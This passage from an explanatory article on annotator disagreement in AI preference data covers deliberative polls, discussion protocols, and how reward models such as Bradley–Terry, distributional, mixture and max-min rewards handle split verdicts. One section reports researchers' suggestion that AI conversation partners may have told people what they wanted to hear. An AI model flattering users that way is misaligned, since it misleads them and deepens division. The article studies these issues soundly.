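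Such juries require sensitive information about annotators, including race and sometimes sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover from the data. Gupta and colleagues reduce the amount needed by modelling group membership without other details about individuals. A separate risk is that a developer could choose a jury because of the verdicts it gives. The developer can make this harder by allocating the seats before seeing any predictions, then reporting how many decisions would change under other reasonable allocations.

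## Using discussion to see which disagreements remain

An annotator model can predict how Ben would judge a response today, but not how he would judge it after Ann pointed out a warning he had overlooked or explained why she thinks such warnings don't matter. A developer can find out by having the two of them discuss the response and then judge it again. Some disagreements disappear once people share definitions, evidence and reasons, and whether one does is a clue to where it came from.

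### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe its purpose as finding out what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. The method has these steps:

1. Organisers draw a random, representative sample and poll it.
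2. Participants read a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked.
3. They discuss the proposals in small, moderated groups.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who hold competing views.
5. The organisers ask everyone the original questions again.
6. Ideally, a control group answers both polls without taking part in anything else.

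Fishkin's laboratory ran such a poll for Meta in October 2023, on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with 1,108 more in control groups. They measure the effect of taking part as:

effect = participants' change − control group's change

For example, one proposal would let chatbots use past conversations without informing the user. Average support among US participants fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after they discussed it. Support in the control group also fell by nearly 0.4 points, so the effect of the discussion was a drop of only 0.595 points. Without a control group, the organisers would have attributed the whole drop to the discussion.

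Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each country. They found significant effects on 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant effects in the 144 comparisons, and they found 30, so the event changed some opinions, but most averages did not detectably move. The researchers count the unchanged opinions as considered judgments too, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

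An average can also move while people remain about as divided. On the proposal about past conversations, US opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%, and support fell from 43.7% to 34.0%. Excluding "don't knows", the chance that two randomly chosen participants held the same position (opposed, in favour or in the middle) rose only from about 41% to 43%. A developer diagnosing disagreement therefore has to measure agreement between individuals as well as the average.

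The control group doesn't show which part of the event changed people's minds. Between the two polls, the share of US participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and some of them may have learnt more from using a chatbot than from the discussion. The sample also wasn't fully random, because the polling firm YouGov recruited from panels that people had chosen to join, and about 39% of those it invited took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for any unusual interest in the topic or willingness to give up a weekend for it.

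### Voting on statements and settling labels

Online tools such as Polis and Remesh collect opinions from far more people. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software identifies groups of people who vote alike and statements with broad support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a process built on separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind them.

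In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh to write guidelines for AI assistants. Participants learned about an issue, answered open questions and voted on a small share of other people's answers, and software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. One question was how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when medical opinion is divided. An estimated 55% agreed that it should describe the debate and give the arguments, and an estimated 55% also agreed that it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. If these estimates are right, at least 10% agreed with both, but the votes don't show which policy those people would choose if they had to pick one.

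Konya and colleagues looked for "bridging" answers, which have high support even in the group that likes them least. The answer about describing the debate had at least 51% support in every age, gender and religious group shown. Another answer with 55% support, which referred users to a US health agency, had only 46% among people under 34, so a bridging method would prefer the answer about describing the debate. GPT-4 turned bridging answers into draft guidelines, which experts and a second public group then helped revise. The team did this for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 participants. Public support for the final guidelines was 75% to 81%, and at least 70% in every demographic group.

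That result is impressive for anyone who needs a policy, and a developer could also train a model on publicly written principles like these. It is less useful for diagnosing disagreement, because the process identifies what people already agree on and leaves out the rest.

In adjudication, annotators who disagree about an item discuss it until they settle on one label. This makes the dataset tidier, but the label doesn't show whether an annotator changed their mind or just gave in. In a deliberative poll, participants don't have to agree, and each answers the second poll individually.

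### What each source of disagreement predicts

The three-source model suggests what discussion should do to each kind of disagreement:

| Source | What discussion should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived strength | Shrink the gap once people share a definition or look at the same evidence | Ben finds the warning in the last sentence |
| A consideration someone overlooked | Shrink the gap once another person mentions it | Ann hadn't thought about children reading the answer |
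| A consideration someone rejects | Leave the gap, though each can now explain the other's view | Ann thinks warnings are not the chatbot's job |
| Weights | Possibly leave the gap, even after attribute ratings converge | Both see the risk and count it, but Ben minds it more |

These are hypotheses with mostly indirect evidence, and some differences will not fit them. A difference in weights can also shrink, as it did in the early experiments that Dhami and Olsson review. A difference in perception can last, because someone who has always heard a phrase as a joke may still hear it that way after a long explanation.

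### What crowd workers could settle

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements discussion can settle. They recruited 316 US crowd workers for two tasks, which were to decide whether a product review was sarcastic and, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of text chat, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

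Groups were less likely to resolve a case if their members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' fitted model, a group that would otherwise have an 80% chance of resolving its case has about a 32% chance if all its members call the case subjective, and about a 48% chance if they all blame a vague definition.

This fits the idea that some disagreements are harder to resolve through discussion than others, but workers gave these reasons after the discussion. Some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. A developer should also ask workers before the discussion what they think the cause is, as Schaekermann and colleagues did, and check whether their answers predict the outcome.

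The workers' comments partly support the hypotheses about perception and overlooked considerations. Some said that the definition of "lived in" had made the answer clear, or that other workers had pointed out details they had missed. Workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition to consult, but cases in that task were no less likely to be resolved overall, so resolving a disagreement depends on more than a written definition.

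Discussion also made workers more accurate on 25 sentences with known answers. Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without talking, one after seeing how others had voted, and neither improved significantly. With only 26 and 24 people in these groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the comparison suggests that exchanging reasons helped workers more than reconsidering alone.

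### Separating doubt from opposition

A disagreement may not be worth discussing if the annotators are unsure how to rate the item. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) identify such cases by asking each annotator for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range means the annotator is unsure. Two narrow ranges that don't overlap mean the annotators disagree and each is fairly sure.

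They measure ambiguity as the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, they calculate how much of each person's range the other person's range covers, and compare this with the overlap expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected overlap equals the width of the other range. For two annotators:

disagreement = average of (expected overlap − actual overlap)

| Ann's range | Ben's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
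|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.80 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| 0.00–0.40 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05–0.10 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the top row, Ann and Ben are both unsure, and their ranges overlap more than chance would predict. In the middle row, their ranges don't overlap at all. In the bottom row, Ann and Ben are certain and at opposite ends of the scale, yet their disagreement score is close to zero because such narrow ranges would rarely overlap by chance anyway. A developer should also look at the distance between the midpoints of the ranges, or they could miss the firmest conflicts.

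Chen and Zhang tested added context as a remedy for ambiguity and new guidelines as a remedy for disagreement. To produce the guidelines, they had 40 workers discuss items in groups of two or three and write rules to prevent similar disputes. They then gave the guidelines to new annotators, so the experiment measures the effect of the guidelines rather than of taking part in a discussion. Annotators rated how similar two words are in one task and how toxic a Wikipedia comment is in the other, with 50 items per task. For each task, 25 workers rated the plain items, 25 rated them with context, and 25 rated them with the new guidelines.

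| Change from the plain items | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five. Items chosen for their extreme scores would also tend to score lower when measured again, whatever the researchers did. That would affect both remedies alike, so it is encouraging that only the matching remedy produced a significant fall. However, the significant differences were all between a remedy and the plain items, not between the two remedies.

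When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, average disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%, though neither rise met their threshold for significance. Applying the guidelines to every item made no significant difference either. In a simulation that gave only the worst items their matching remedy (context or guidelines), both averages fell, but again not significantly.

One of the guidelines helps explain why some disagreements remain. It said that "demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", but left annotators to judge how condescending a comment is, so they can still disagree about that. Context can also reveal real ambiguity. The pair "bank, money" became more ambiguous when annotators saw a sentence about a river bank.

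### A protocol for annotators

A developer can adapt the deliberative poll to alignment data by measuring attributes and considerations along with verdicts:

1. **Choose the items.** Pick pairs of responses on which annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own verdicts.
2. **Take the first measurements in private.** Ask for the verdict, then how far the responses differ on each attribute, then whether each attribute should count in this case. A range of ratings helps to show doubt.
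3. **Assign people at random.** One set of annotators joins discussion groups. The rest answer everything twice, after the same interval, as a control for ordinary inconsistency.
4. **Discuss in stages.** Start with definitions and evidence, and have annotators rate the attributes again. Next, discuss what should count, and ask about that again. Finish with priorities. Asking for the verdict after each stage shows when it moved, though people may stick to their last answer to seem consistent.
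5. **Let disagreements stand.** Collect final answers in private and don't pay groups to agree.
6. **Try new pairs.** If annotators have learned a shared standard, they should also agree more on responses they haven't discussed.

Asking what should count is useful because people who give the same rating may treat the same consideration differently. If Ann says that caution shouldn't count in a recipe, and still says so after hearing Ben's reasons, she has rejected it. If she says it should count, she may still give it very little weight.

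### An invented result

Suppose a developer follows this protocol and makes 400 comparisons between two annotators, before and after discussion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribute rating | 70% | 90% |
| Same verdict | 55% | 58% |

Suppose too that the control group hardly changed. The discussion then probably brought the attribute ratings together. With 400 independent comparisons each time, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the change in attributes and 7 for the change in verdicts. The rise in verdict agreement could therefore be chance. (The same people and items appear in many comparisons, so a developer should calculate more realistic margins by resampling whole annotators and items.)

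The developer can conclude that agreeing on the measured attributes was not enough to make the annotators' verdicts agree, but not that the remaining 42% of disagreement comes from annotators weighting those attributes differently. The 10% of ratings that still differ may involve the attribute that decides the verdict, or that attribute may be missing from the list. Annotators may have rejected one of the considerations. Ordinary inconsistency could also account for much of the remaining disagreement.

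A small net change can also hide large changes in both directions. Verdict agreement rises by three points if 3% of comparisons switch to agreement and none switch away, but also if 20% switch to agreement and 17% switch away. Removing a difference in perception can even create a disagreement. Suppose Ann weighs usefulness and caution at 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben does the reverse:

| | Ann sees | Ann's score for A | Ben sees | Ben's score for A |
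|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (+1, −2) | −0.2 | (+2, −2) | −0.4 |
| After | (+2, −2) | +0.4 | (+2, −2) | −0.4 |

Before the discussion, Ann and Ben both vote for B, Ann because she underrates how useful A is. Ben convinces her that A is more useful, and she switches to A. They now agree completely about what the two responses are like but disagree about which is better.

To find out whether different weights explain a disagreement, the developer should look at comparisons where, after discussion, two annotators give the same ratings and count the same attributes as relevant. If their verdicts still differ, and differ again two weeks later, the most likely explanation is that they weight the attributes differently. The developer can then test this explanation with the trade-off pairs used to estimate weights.

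### Forums on how AI should behave

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has continued to run deliberative polls about AI. A later Meta forum had around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on proposals from Colorado's law on automated decisions. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67, respectively.

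A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. They also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants did not want agents to infer a user's culture from location or language.

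So some of the wariness about agents depended on a detail that a short question would leave out. An annotator who marks an agent's bank transfer as unsafe may be assuming that nobody approved it. A developer should tell annotators whether someone did before treating the label as evidence of a difference in values.

The 2023 forum provides another hint that information can reduce disagreement. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals than people who had, and the two groups' views usually moved closer together. Some of their initial disagreement may have come from different ideas of what chatbots are like.

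### Talking to an AI instead

Having each annotator discuss the items with a language model would be much cheaper. Hewitt and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked 4,088 people in the United States for their views on 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects including climate policy, taxes and chatbots. Most participants then discussed their assigned topic with one of six AI models for about ten minutes, while a control group chatted about travel.

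People's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. The average shift on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the original deliberative polls. This didn't happen in the control group, so the topic of the conversation mattered.

But the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. Their spread, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the AI conversations (+0.03). The rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the AI may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

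A developer who replaced group discussion with private AI conversations might therefore overestimate how much disagreement cannot be resolved. Ben would never hear Ann's reasons from Ann herself, and the AI might only give him better arguments for his own view.

### AI mediators and minority views

An AI can also mediate between people. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group can accept. Each person first writes an opinion. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Participants criticise it, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

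In experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Minority opinions influenced the first statements about in proportion to their share of the group, and had more influence than that on the statements written after the round of criticism.

By contrast, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in their position paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, that ordinary AI summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints. The Habermas Machine may avoid this because it takes into account how every member would rank each draft, which a simple request for a summary does not do.

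Leaving a minority's reasons out of the summary would be particularly harmful in a diagnosis. Suppose two of twenty annotators think that warnings insult patients who have taken a medicine for years. If the summary omits this reason, the developer may assume that the two annotators overlooked caution, when they had considered and rejected it. The developer can ask the dissenters whether the summary states their reason correctly, and keep their original comments.

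A group statement also can't replace the second round of private answers, because Ann and Ben may both endorse "responses should balance usefulness and caution" and still vote for different responses.

### Conformity, framing, speaking time and cost

People may change their answers to fit in. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for this in groups that began with two people against one. These groups settled on the original majority's answer about as often as they did not (p = 0.44). This is reassuring, but the other outcomes include cases that stayed unresolved, so some lone dissenters may still have given in. The researchers also paid a bonus to groups that reached consensus. Private answers and pseudonyms reduce the pressure to agree, and having people label the same items again two weeks later shows which changes last.

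A disagreement may also persist after discussion because people avoided the subject. *Working Through Disagreement in Deliberative Forums* (2013) found little evidence that participants commonly explore their differences, and they often dropped issues quickly. In an experiment described in *Context and Medium Matter*, people in online chats voiced disagreement less often and less boldly than people talking face to face, and didn't keep it up. Moderators should put the specific disagreement to the group, and the developer should check the transcript to see whether the group discussed it before calling it irresolvable.

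Organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the questions and writing the briefing. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, and six companies, including Meta, collaborated on the forum about agents. The Living Library describes a paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who commissions such projects and with what remit. Outside advisers help, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can select information from a completely neutral position. In annotation, the definitions frame the question. If a developer defines caution as "includes a warning", annotators will soon agree about caution, but only because they can all recognise a warning. Giving different groups independently written briefings would show whether the same disagreements remain.

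A few confident speakers may also dominate the discussion. Stanford's online platform manages a speaking queue and nudges people who haven't spoken. Enríquez and colleagues favour limits on how often anyone can comment. But Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups with more equal contributions resolved fewer cases, and were less often right when they did agree. Perhaps one person sometimes had the decisive evidence and wrote more to explain it. A developer should make sure that everyone can give a reason, but needn't require equal speaking time, and should check whether verdicts moved towards whoever wrote the most.

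Discussion is also expensive. Chen and Zhang paid each of their 40 discussants $20 to discuss ten items, or about $8 per item, compared with $0.30 to $0.50 for one person's rating. Schaekermann and colleagues lost about a fifth of their workers before the last stage and had to exclude 110 of 418 groups. It makes sense to reserve discussion for a small sample of items on which people firmly disagree, then use cheaper ratings to check whether the same pattern holds in the rest of the data.

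## Choosing a training response for each kind of disagreement

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, and the split remains after screening and discussion. The developer should choose what to train on based on what the annotators disagree about.

They may disagree about a fact, such as which response gives the correct dose. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time, so more votes bring the developer closer to the truth. (This works only if annotators are right more often than not. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong 98% of the time, and the developer needs an expert.)

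Alternatively, both responses may be accurate, and 60% of people may care more about usefulness while 40% care more about caution. With 101 votes, the developer can estimate the split to within about ten percentage points, and with 10,000 votes, to within one. More votes can't show that the 40% are wrong, because their preference for caution isn't a mistake.

A Bradley–Terry reward model can't tell these cases apart. It fits the same difference in reward to both, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. Training then rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the best trade-off between the two is:

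chance of giving A = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41/β))

The chance that the model gives response A rises from 60% when the penalty strength β is 1 to 69% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 0.1. A weak penalty helps if A has the correct dose. But if the split is about priorities, the 40% of people who prefer the other response get it only 2% of the time when β is 0.1.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

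| Source of disagreement | Training response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Error or non-attitude | Repair the task and ask again, or exclude the verdict | Removing sincere dissenters |
| Perceived strength, where evidence can decide | Look up the answer or ask someone with relevant expertise | Choosing experts who share a blind spot |
| Perceived strength, where it can't | Give definitions and reference examples, then average the remaining differences | Settling a question of values through a definition |
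| Considerations | Decide in the guidelines what counts, or keep both standards and record which one each verdict follows | Imposing one view, or training on contradictory labels |
| Weights | Use a separate reward for each attribute with explicit weights, condition on the user or context, or state a rule for combining people's preferences | Hiding a choice of values inside a number |

When annotators disagree about how strong a difference is, the developer should average their attribute ratings rather than their verdicts. If Ann sees a difference of +2 in usefulness and −1 in caution, and Ben sees +1 and −2, the averages are +1.5 and −1.5. The developer can then apply its chosen weights to these averages.

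For differences in weights, the most transparent option is to train one reward model per attribute and add up their scores. *MPO* (2025) sets out the usual form, in which the weights are never negative and sum to 1. With two attributes, it is:

reward = w × usefulness reward + (1 − w) × caution reward

In the earlier medical example, Ann's weights correspond to w = 0.6 and Ben's to w = 0.4. The developer can use one value of w for recipes and another for medicines, or let users choose. Cao and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest that fitting new weights needs few labels. But the developer still has to decide whose labels to fit, and an average of everyone's weights may suit nobody.

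### What pooled comparisons add up to

Many developers don't choose a rule for combining preferences, but pooling the votes applies one anyway. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it is. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

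Borda count of A = average chance that A beats another response

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward. The results can be odd. Suppose response A gives exact doses, B is vaguer and recommends a pharmacist, and C refuses to answer. The 60% of annotators who care more about usefulness rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

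| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Fitted to these figures, the formula predicts only a 42% chance that someone prefers A to B. A would have won if the developer had left out the refusal. The 60% could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would lower B's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

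Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students, while some poorer students badly need the information. Suppose mentioning the grants is worth +10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to each of the other 80%. The average benefit is +1.2, yet 80% of users would vote against mentioning them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons there are.

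Pooling does work if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Careless but unbiased annotators produce roughly this kind of noise, which is why pooling can be a good response to error but a bad one to conflicting priorities.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by how far the average user's satisfaction can fall short of the best achievable in the worst case. For standard RLHF, this shortfall can be exponentially large or unbounded, depending on which pairs the developer samples. Nash learning, which trains a model to win head-to-head comparisons against any alternative, has the smallest worst-case shortfall any method can achieve. In the example above, it would choose A, which beats both of the others.

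### What annotators disagree about in practice

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such conflicts occur in two real preference datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). The study counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. It found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

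The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
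| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Three of them labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the causes of disagreement (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

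However, these categories describe what annotators disagree about, which doesn't always show whether they noticed different things or weighed the same things differently. Two people who disagree about a 356-word answer can presumably both see that it is long, so they probably disagree about whether length matters or how much. With errors, one annotator may have missed a mistake that the other noticed, or both may have noticed it but disagreed about how serious it was. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities. The first calls for fact-checking, and the second for a decision about how heavily to penalise mistakes.

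They also tested whether reward models treat contested pairs differently. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated scores rated one response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed. The gap was still 1.22 points when annotators diverged, and 1.34 when annotators on both sides had strong preferences. Bradley–Terry models also gave similar rewards in contested and agreed cases, even when the researchers trained them on every annotator's vote.

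AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when agreement was high (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18%. A developer who tests models with such a judge may therefore penalise models that are cautious by design. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested prompts from general benchmarks.

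*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats disagreement mainly as noise to correct, and estimates that the noise in some public datasets approaches 50%. Labels with 50% noise would be no better than coin flips. But two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences would produce the same pooled labels, so before correcting for noise, a developer should check whether annotators give the same verdict when they see the same comparison again.

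### Soft labels and rewards with a spread

The easiest alternative to a majority label is a soft label, the share s of annotators who prefer A. If p is the model's predicted chance that someone prefers A, training minimises:

loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals s, so a 60/40 split produces a small difference in reward, whereas a majority label would treat the pair as if annotators had been unanimous. But soft labels contain no more information than the individual votes, so indecision and firm opposition can still look the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that soft labels shrink the difference between the two rewards but don't record disagreement separately.

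A distributional reward model tries to record it by giving each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. If both rewards follow normal distributions, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A response that people judge very differently should get a large σ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on a dataset where annotators had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion applied to each comparison. An ordinary model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Two versions of a distributional model did no better when the researchers ranked responses by mean score (30.5% and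 32.1%). Ranking by a very low point of each distribution, so that disputed responses scored worse, reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Avoiding disputed responses makes sense when the dispute is about danger, but in other disputes it can hurt a minority. Information about Pell Grants would also get widely spread ratings, because a few students value it highly and most don't want it. A model that avoids disputed responses would be even less likely to mention the grants.

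Distributional models can also identify contested pairs, though not very reliably. Zhang and colleagues improved on the earlier training method by using ties and the strength of each preference. Their best model on HelpSteer2 gave a contested pair a higher disagreement score than an agreed one about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. The distributional model is accurate enough to choose pairs for a second look, but not to decide automatically which labels to preserve.

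There is also a mathematical problem. If one doubles every μ and every σ, the predicted preferences stay the same, so comparisons can't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchor questions about each response: does it pass a low bar, and does it pass a high one? If the bars are at t₁ and t₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the shares that pass, then:

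σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of people think a response passes the low bar and 50% think it passes the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so μ and σ are both 1. If 98% think it passes the low bar instead, μ is still 1 but σ is about 0.5, because people agree more closely.

With anchors, a reward model trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. On a second benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than at least two of the three anchored versions. The anchors in these experiments were scores from another reward model or an AI judge, not from people. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information in those scores, and the spread may not measure human disagreement. A developer who wants to measure human disagreement should ask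 several people both questions.

### Mixtures of rewards

Instead of one reward with a spread, a developer can train several reward models, each with a consistent view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a share of the total weight and require:

total weight of the models that prefer A ≈ share of annotators who prefer A

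For the 60/40 split, one model with weight 0.6 could prefer A and another with weight 0.4 could prefer B. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can match annotators' preferences closely. The number of models needed for an average squared error of ε is proportional to 1/ε.

This method works without records of who gave each vote, but it can't identify the groups. Suppose annotators split 60/40 in favour of the more useful response on two pairs. Anywhere from 20% to 60% of them may have chosen it both times, so different mixtures fit the vote shares equally well. A developer who wants models that correspond to real groups of people needs annotator identifiers.

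The developer then has to decide how to use the mixture. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways: show users several answers or combine them into one, choose the model that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps the answers varied, but fewer users get the one they prefer. If users are split 60/40 like the annotators, they get their preferred answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60%, and asking users what they want could satisfy nearly everyone. Variety may justify random choice for a story, but there is little reason to choose at random how cautious an answer about medicines is.

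### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise [lowest average reward of any group − β × drift from the original model]

To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

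One test of the max-min objective used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on this unequal data beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard, but only 45.1% by the minority's. With the max-min objective, it won 57.5% by the majority's standard and 60.0% by the minority's. These results are encouraging, but the simulated groups had unusually clear preferences, the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the results.

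The next example shows how the rule differs from maximising the average. A new response, D, gives the dose with a prominent warning.

| Response | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Average | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |

A has the highest average, but max-min selects D, which is tolerable for everyone. That seems a good result here, but the rule doesn't account for group size, so 1% of annotators can have as much influence as the other 99%. If that 1% were clicking carelessly, the developer would be training the model to fit noise. Screening for error therefore matters even more with this rule than with a majority vote.

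The rule also needs rewards that are comparable across groups, which annotators' comparisons don't provide. Adding 6 to all the smaller group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged, but the lower of the two groups' rewards would then be 8 for A, 4 for B and 7 for D, and max-min would choose A. A developer has to set a common starting point, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the original model, and should report that choice when describing the rule.

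### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

The format of the data also affects what the model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, and about three people rated each response. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

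The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in several ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. The table shows the average change in toxicity from the untrained models, so a more negative number means less toxicity.

| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
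| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote. Graded ratings also look worth collecting, because the five-point scale did 22% better than the two-point one.

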